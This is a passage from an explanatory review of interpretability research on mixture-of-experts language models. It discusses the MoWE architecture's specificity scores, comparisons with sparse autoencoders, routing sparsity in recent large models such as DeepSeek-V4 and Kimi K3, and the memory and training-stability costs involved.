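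### Thirty-two hidden causes

Mankash and colleagues tested that on an artificial task. Each example starts with one of 32 hidden causes, which makes certain bits likely to turn on in two lists. The model sees the first list, of 256 bits, and has to predict the second, of 128. Each cause favours 18 bits in the first list, which turn on with probability 0.85, and eight in the second, which turn on with probability 0.95. All other bits turn on with probability 0.02. The two lists are separate random draws, so the model has to work out the cause.

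They trained a dense model, an ordinary MoE model and a MoWE model, twice each. The routed models ran four of 32 experts, and each MoWE expert owned four of the 128 residual coordinates. All three designs got the entire target right in 6.0% of cases. That is about as well as any model can do, because even someone who knew the cause would be right with probability

$$0.95^8 \times 0.98^{120} \approx 0.059$$

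The routers also did about equally well. The choice of experts carried 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the ordinary MoE model and 3.01 in MoWE, out of a maximum of $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$.

To see where the models store this information, Mankash and colleagues measured the absolute correlation between each coordinate and each cause, then rescaled each coordinate's 32 values to sum to one. A coordinate's *purity* is the largest of these shares, and its *effective number of causes* is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. For example, a coordinate with a share of 0.6 for one cause and 0.1 for each of four others has a purity of 0.6 and an effective number of 3.4.

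MoWE's coordinates had higher purity and fewer effective causes than those of the other two models. Setting one expert's slice to zero also harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes than it did in the ordinary MoE model. Since the ordinary model predicted just as well, it must have represented the causes too, but along directions that didn't match its coordinates.

The task suits MoWE well because exactly one cause is present at a time and there are as many experts as causes, so superposition is unnecessary. The result shows that private coordinates can line features up with the axes, but not that they separate features that would otherwise have to share a dimension.

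Private coordinates also don't make the router sort inputs by meaning. In another artificial task, with 16 groups of features, a MoWE model without a load-balancing loss reconstructed 97.3% of inputs exactly, yet its choice of experts carried only 0.009 nats of information about the group. A very weak balancing loss raised this to 1.56 nats, but one 500 times stronger gave only 0.31 nats. The very weak loss also gave the best reconstruction.

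### The specificity score

Language models have no list of known causes, so Mankash and colleagues relied on automated descriptions, as in the earlier swapping test. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, wrote and rated the descriptions. The researchers took at most one passage from each of 1,024 texts so one document could not dominate the sample.

The specificity score corrects for descriptions vague enough to fit many coordinates. Let $r$ be the average rating with the coordinate's own description, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$ the average with a description borrowed from another coordinate in the same layer. Then

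$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

If a coordinate's own description scores 0.60 and a borrowed one scores 0.20, the specificity is $0.40/0.80 = 0.50$, because the coordinate's own description scores halfway between the borrowed one and a perfect one. If the borrowed description also scored 0.60, the specificity would be zero.

The language models had 19 layers and trained on 10 billion tokens, half scientific text and half source code. The ordinary MoE baseline, which the research group released as FAIRC's *Standard MoE 768, 19 Layers*, also runs 38 of 768 eight-neuron experts, but each expert writes to the full width. With so many small experts, the baseline is much finer-grained than most MoE models in use. The losses below are averages over two training runs, and the ratings come from 100 coordinates in each layer of one model per design.

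| Model | Loss (nats) | Own description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary MoE | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

MoWE had the highest specificity, and it beat the ordinary MoE model in 18 of 19 layers. Its descriptions fit their own coordinates no better than the ordinary MoE model's did, so its whole advantage over that model comes from borrowed descriptions, which fit much worse in MoWE. Borrowed descriptions also account for most of its lead over the dense model. If MoWE had matched the dense model's score of 0.317 on them, its specificity would have been only 0.42.

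The 95% confidence interval for MoWE's lead over the dense model is 0.095 to 0.204. It comes from resampling layers and coordinates within one trained model of each kind, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. There is some support from a smaller pilot, where ratings in one layer of a ten-layer MoWE model were 0.26 higher for the original coordinates than for rotated ones, compared with 0.03 higher in a dense model.

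MoWE's experts were easier to read, but its loss was 0.197 nats higher than the ordinary MoE model's, giving a perplexity of 11.2 instead of 9.2. The ordinary model used 3.3% more computation and had a third more parameters, which are the output weights that MoWE's rule removes. The comparison can't separate the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of restricting where the experts may write. MoWE did slightly better than the dense model, which used almost the same computation but had far fewer parameters.

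### Outputs without a preferred basis

The low scores of the other two models are to be expected. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced the normalisation in a 200-million-parameter transformer with a version that treats all directions alike, then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The rotation had almost no effect on the model's loss. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that independently trained transformers of the same design differ by roughly a random rotation of the stream, so coordinate 402 in one model has no counterpart in another.

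The symmetry is not perfect in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found extreme values in 20 to 60 of 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. They tentatively attribute these to the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Even if Adam created a preference for certain coordinates in the dense and ordinary MoE models, rotation changed their specificity by no more than chance could explain.

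As noted earlier, low scores for output coordinates reveal nothing about the hidden neurons that Herbst and colleagues probed.

MoWE limits which coordinates of the residual stream each expert can write to, which rules out most rotations of the stream. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), rotating the stream doesn't change what a transformer computes unless some part of the model cannot absorb the rotation. MoWE's rule cannot absorb it, because each expert would then write to all the coordinates. Renumbering the coordinates or flipping their signs preserves the rule, but few other changes do.

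Mankash and colleagues report no scores for the ordinary MoE model's 6,144 hidden neurons. Scoring them in the same way, after multiplying each by its routing weight, would make the comparison more informative. If they were as distinctive as MoWE's coordinates, the new layer would mainly have moved the readable units from inside the experts to their outputs. That could still be useful, since later layers receive the outputs directly, but it would be a smaller achievement than making the model's features clearer.

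### Coordinates that are usually zero

On average, a MoWE coordinate is zero on 95% of tokens, and this may be enough to make its description more distinctive. In a dense layer, every coordinate is active on every token, so its strongest passages will tend to be those where the layer's whole output is large. If output vectors were twice as long on code as on prose, a value three standard deviations out on a code token would be six standard deviations out on a prose token, and almost any direction's strongest passages would be code. A MoWE coordinate is zero on such a passage unless the router picks its expert.

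The passages fit this explanation. In MoWE, 39% of the strongest passages were code, and two coordinates shared 4.3% of their top texts on average. Rotation, which gives every coordinate a value on every token, raised these figures to 60% and 10.8%. The ordinary MoE model's original coordinates were similar to MoWE's rotated ones, at 56% and 9.9%. Mankash and colleagues use these numbers to explain why broad descriptions of code fit so many directions. But rotation removes both the zeros and the learned axes, so either change could have caused the drop from 0.523 to 0.384.

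Work on SAEs gives another reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the directions of SAE features or their activity patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap and colleagues likewise got high description scores from untrained transformers. Testing an untrained MoWE model, or one with a fixed random router, would show how much of the 0.523 comes from inactivity alone, but the published results include neither control.

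Infrequent activation is probably not the whole explanation, though. Mankash and colleagues fitted an SAE with 12,288 entries, 38 of them active per token, to the dense model's outputs. Its features were active far less often than MoWE's coordinates, yet their specificity was 0.489, no higher than MoWE's. Borrowed descriptions scored almost the same for both, at 0.159 and 0.162.

### MoWE or a sparse autoencoder

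That SAE is also the practical alternative to a new architecture. MoWE's coordinates scored 0.035 higher, but the confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070, so the two are about equal. An SAE fitted to MoWE's outputs scored 0.556, only slightly more than the coordinates. This small gain is unsurprising because the output has 38 non-zero coordinates and the SAE has 38 active entries, so an SAE could reproduce the output exactly by giving each coordinate one entry for positive values and one for negative.

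Equal specificity does not mean that the two methods find equally many features, because the score is an average over units. A layer with a few hundred distinctive units can match one with several thousand. MoWE has 768 coordinates per layer, while the dense model's SAE has about 5,900 entries that became active and 52% that never did. MoWE's coordinates have the advantage of being the model's actual output, whereas the SAE left 6.2% of the dense model's output variance unexplained.

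Mankash and colleagues did not fit an SAE to the ordinary MoE model, though that is the comparison a developer would most want to see. If an SAE on that model also reached a specificity near 0.5, the combination would offer similar readability and much better predictions, but the developer would have to fit a second network and accept its errors.

### Following and changing a prediction

Mankash and colleagues traced why MoWE completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". From the 722 coordinates active across the layers, they picked a chain of four whose descriptions, written beforehand, concerned numbers and measurements. Setting all four to zero lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79, while 95% of comparable random groups lowered it by less than 0.15. But the probability of "degrees" fell only from 0.715 to 0.670, so the scores of the competing words must have fallen almost as much.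 They also took the seven largest positive values from the first prompt, multiplied them by 1.5, and copied them into "A rectangle has four". The top prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees", which happened with none of 500 random sets. The researchers chose the prompts and the scaling while building the example, so it illustrates what the coordinates allow.

They also tried to steer the model towards refusing requests for instructions on making explosives. They stored seven coordinate values from one partly written refusal and added them whenever the model had written "I am". On all 100 test requests, the top prediction became a word that could begin a refusal. The corresponding seven values from the dense model had no effect, but a dense model's features are spread over all the coordinates, so a fairer comparison would be a steering direction that uses all of them. Six of MoWE's seven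 coordinates had descriptions involving auxiliary verbs, contractions, negation or similar function words, and nearly every successful change was to the word "not". The stored values may therefore have encoded "not" after "I am" more than any idea of refusing.

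## What remains mixed, and what the approach costs

If an MoE model had a separate neuron for every feature its feed-forward layers compute, researchers could see what each of those layers adds to the residual stream. They would still have to work out how the stream stores these additions, how attention moves them between tokens, and how later layers combine them.

### Millions of neurons, thousands of dimensions

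Extra experts widen the feed-forward layer but not the residual stream. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 61 layers. Each layer has 384 routed experts and one *shared expert*, which processes every token. With 3,072 neurons per expert, the model has about 72 million neurons, but its residual stream has only 7,168 components. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, there would still be about 10,000 neurons for each dimension of the stream.

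Most of these neurons are idle on any one token, but the rest still outnumber the dimensions. The six selected experts and the shared expert have 21,504 neurons, or three per component. If they all wrote with equal strength in random directions, the noise in reading any one of them would have a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{21{,}504}{7{,}168}} \approx 1.7$$

compared with a signal of 1. If only 2% of them were active, the noise would be about 0.25. Real activations differ greatly in size and training can find better directions than random ones, so 1.7 is too pessimistic. But the noise depends on how many neurons are active, and adding idle experts does nothing to reduce it.

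DeepSeek-V4 enlarges the residual stream by carrying four parallel streams instead of one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines how a smaller version, V4-Flash, reads from and writes to them. Even counting all four streams, V4-Pro has about 2,500 neurons per stream component, and each layer works on a single combination of the streams that has the original width.

Researchers still use SAEs to separate features in MoE models. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) fitted them to the activations of DeepSeek-R1. Lasy and colleagues used SAE features from the residual stream to predict which experts the router would choose in gpt-oss-20b. Their predictions generally got worse as they allowed fewer active features per token, which suggests that routing depends on many features at once. However, an SAE with fewer active features also reconstructs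 the stream less accurately, which could explain some of the decline.

MoWE's experts write to separate coordinates, but this keeps their outputs apart only within one layer's update. Mankash and colleagues acknowledge that attention and later layers may combine them again. Even if they don't, contributions from different layers add up in the residual stream, and later layers receive only the total. Coordinate 402, for example, belongs to a different expert in each of the 19 layers, and the attention layers also write to it. If routing were even and independent between layers, about a quarter of the coordinates would receive contributions from two or more experts on a given token.

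### Attention

None of the routed designs described so far changes attention, where features can also share dimensions. An attention *head* carries information from one token to another through a limited number of dimensions. Each head in V4-Pro has 512, while the stream has 7,168, so a head can't give every feature a separate direction. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a model may spread a feature across several heads, and that it isn't obvious how to separate such features with an SAE. They suggest limiting how many heads can connect the same two tokens, much as one can limit how many neurons are active.

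Making attention more efficient may also make it harder to interpret. Some of V4-Pro's attention layers compress their stored information about earlier text by a factor of four and others by a factor of 128, although a separate branch keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. A single compressed entry can therefore combine information from many words. If a feed-forward neuron responds to "security" after "social", a description of that neuron doesn't explain how attention gave it information about "social".

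### Readable parts in trillions of combinations

A layer that runs eight of 128 experts, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, can choose them in

$$\binom{128}{8} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{12}$$

ways. This number exaggerates the problem within a single layer. The experts' weighted outputs simply add up, so someone who understood all 128 experts could calculate the update for any set of eight.

The difficulty arises when later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum. If two experts each supply one input to a neuron that computes a logical AND, neither expert's effect can be described without the other. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 neurons, so there are 9.7 billion possible direct connections between neurons in two adjacent layers. Almost none of these would be exactly zero, because directions in the stream overlap.

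Routing choices are also related beyond adjacent layers. In *Beyond the Previous Layer*, Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) tried to predict a router's scores from the experts chosen in earlier layers. In OLMoE, the choices in the previous layer explained 60% of the variance in the scores, and those in the previous eleven layers explained 67%. In JetMoE, looking back four layers instead of one added 14 percentage points at one depth and 21 at another. A map of transitions between adjacent layers would therefore miss part of the pattern. These results don't mean that one expert causes a later one to run, since both choices may depend on some lasting property of the token.

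Herbst and colleagues see experts as modules whose order researchers could trace, but they leave the tracing to future work. There is little theory to guide this work. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the field needs a clearer account of how small circuits combine into abilities such as reasoning and planning.

### The routing of current models

Herbst and colleagues argue that developers are making models more monosemantic as a side effect of using more experts and running a smaller share of them. Routing has become sparser. DeepSeek-V4's report and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* give enough detail to compare two of the largest open-weight models of 2026 with the sparsest model that Herbst and colleagues tested.

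| Model | Routed experts used | Ratio | Routed neurons per layer | Routed neurons run per token | Neurons run per stream component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.063 | 98,304 | 6,144 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 256 | 0.023 | 524,288 | 12,288 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 384 | 0.016 | 1,179,648 | 18,432 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 0.018 | 2,752,512 | 49,152 | 6.9 |

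Other large models are less sparse. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) lists eight active experts out of 256 for GLM-5, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists eight out of 128 for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

These models have the width that the argument for monosemantic neurons requires. V4-Pro has 165 routed neurons per stream component in each layer, compared with four in the original transformer. But these models achieve their low routing ratios by adding experts, without reducing the number of neurons that run on each token. V4-Pro runs about as many neurons per stream component as an ordinary dense layer, and Kimi K3 runs more. PEER, by contrast, runs at most 128 neurons from a pool of a million.

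Even at these ratios, routing alone can't keep a rare feature's neuron inactive whenever the feature is absent. If tokens were spread equally across experts, each V4-Pro expert would run on 15,625 of every million tokens, while one of its neurons might be for a feature that occurs on only one of those 15,625.

The activation functions in these models don't help much to make neurons inside an expert sparse. DeepSeek-V4 uses SwiGLU, which rarely gives exact zeros. It limits one branch to values between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10, but this affects only large values. Kimi K3 uses another gated function, SiTU-GLU. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes it as part of a fix for activations that grew too large. Neither DeepSeek-V4's limits nor SiTU-GLU is meant to produce sparsity.

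Some measures that make sparse routing practical work against readability. Kimi K3's routed experts operate in a compressed space of 3,584 dimensions, half the width of the residual stream. According to Neurohive, this compression made it possible to scale to 896 experts, because sending full-width vectors to many experts creates too much traffic. But all the features the experts use then have to fit into half as many dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues showed in toy networks that adding neurons after a bottleneck can't restore information lost in it.

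DeepSeek-V4 also applies a weak balancing loss within each sequence, and balancing over such small groups may discourage experts from specialising by subject. Its first three layers use *hash routing*, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, so those experts have no learned routing to give them a coherent set of inputs. Comparing their neurons with those in the next few layers would be an easy, though imperfect, test of whether learned routing makes neurons cleaner.

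### Memory and idle experts

V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters per token, about 3% of its total, but all 1.6 trillion have to be stored. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. At four bits per weight, the format SemiAnalysis lists for Kimi K3, its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Keeping most experts in cheaper memory is possible but slow. *MaskCoFT* (2026) explains that successive tokens can select different experts, so the GPU often has to fetch the ones it needs. One V4-Pro expert has 66 million weights, or 33 megabytes at four bits each. If none of the experts were already on the GPU, fetching six in each of 61 layers would move about 12 gigabytes per token. A connection that carries 64 gigabytes a second would then limit the model to about five tokens a second.

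Many of the stored neurons seem to contribute little. Zhou and colleagues removed the quarter of neurons that mattered least across several kinds of text, and six MoE models kept an average of 91–98% of their performance. Removing half the neurons reduced GPU memory by 36–43%. Much of the extra width may be wasted, but benchmarks are a poor test of rare features. A neuron for an obscure person's name could be monosemantic and still look dispensable, so pruning might remove exactly the neurons that the argument for width predicts.

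Rare use also makes neurons harder to study. If V4-Pro's experts shared tokens evenly, a sample of ten million tokens would give each routed expert about 156,000. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about ten times in the whole sample, which is too few examples to describe the feature and test the description on fresh text.

### Keeping the router stable

DeepSeek's developers report repeated spikes in V4's training loss, consistently tied to extreme values in the MoE layers. Routing seemed to make these values worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The developers reduced the problem by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, a method they call *anticipatory routing*. It adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so they turn it on only after a spike. They also put limits on SwiGLU, and say they don't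 yet fully understand why either method works.

Designs meant to be interpretable also have trouble training stably. Mankash and colleagues made 25 complete or partial training runs to find stable settings for MoWE's router. They settled on a weak balancing loss and a second penalty on large routing scores. In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao and colleagues note that simplifying the experts leaves a model sensitive to uneven loads. Any further constraint, such as MoE-X's preference for sparse experts, has to work alongside the measures that keep training stable.

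Nobody knows how such constraints behave at the scale of current models. MoWE has 274 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens. The dense model that uses about the same computation has 104 million parameters. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has more active parameters than MoWE, so its training took roughly a million times as much computation. MoWE's results also changed with scale in ways that a small trial would have missed. A ten-layer version predicted text worse than its dense counterpart after about 5 billion tokens, whereas the 19-layer version overtook its counterpart after about 5.5 billion.

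### Whether readable models can compete

Sharkey and colleagues consider MoE a plausible route to interpretability because experts may become individually interpretable if there are enough of them and they activate sparsely enough. But they also write that many attempts to encourage interpretable activations have not performed competitively and have allowed "superposition to sneak through". SoLU, for example, still let features spread over small activations.

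That assessment dates from January 2025, before MoE-X and MoWE. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still concluded that interpretable designs typically do worse than ordinary models on large, complex tasks. Its examples are weight-sparse transformers and models that make predictions through a set of named concepts, so the conclusion isn't based specifically on routed models.

Proponents have not answered Sharkey and colleagues point by point, but they dispute that readability has to reduce performance. Yang and colleagues say intrinsic interpretability aims to make networks easier to understand without sacrificing performance, and they present MoE-X as a way to avoid extensive use of SAEs. Herbst and colleagues suggest that very sparse routing might eliminate the "interpretability tax". Ordinary MoE models are competitive, since developers choose them for their performance. Moonshot AI says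 sparser routing and other changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. But this addresses only the complaint about performance. Herbst and colleagues concede that some superposition probably remains within experts and could also occur between them, and they lacked the GPU memory to test the largest models.

The proponents' case is stronger when the alternative is an SAE. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. SAEs also take a lot of computation to run on wide models. For one layer of V4-Pro, the input side of an SAE with a million entries would need about 7.2 billion multiplications per token, about 15 times as many as the layer's active experts. If researchers want to be able to inspect a model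 on every token, an architecture with readable neurons could be somewhat less efficient than an ordinary MoE model and still need less computation than an ordinary MoE model with SAEs.
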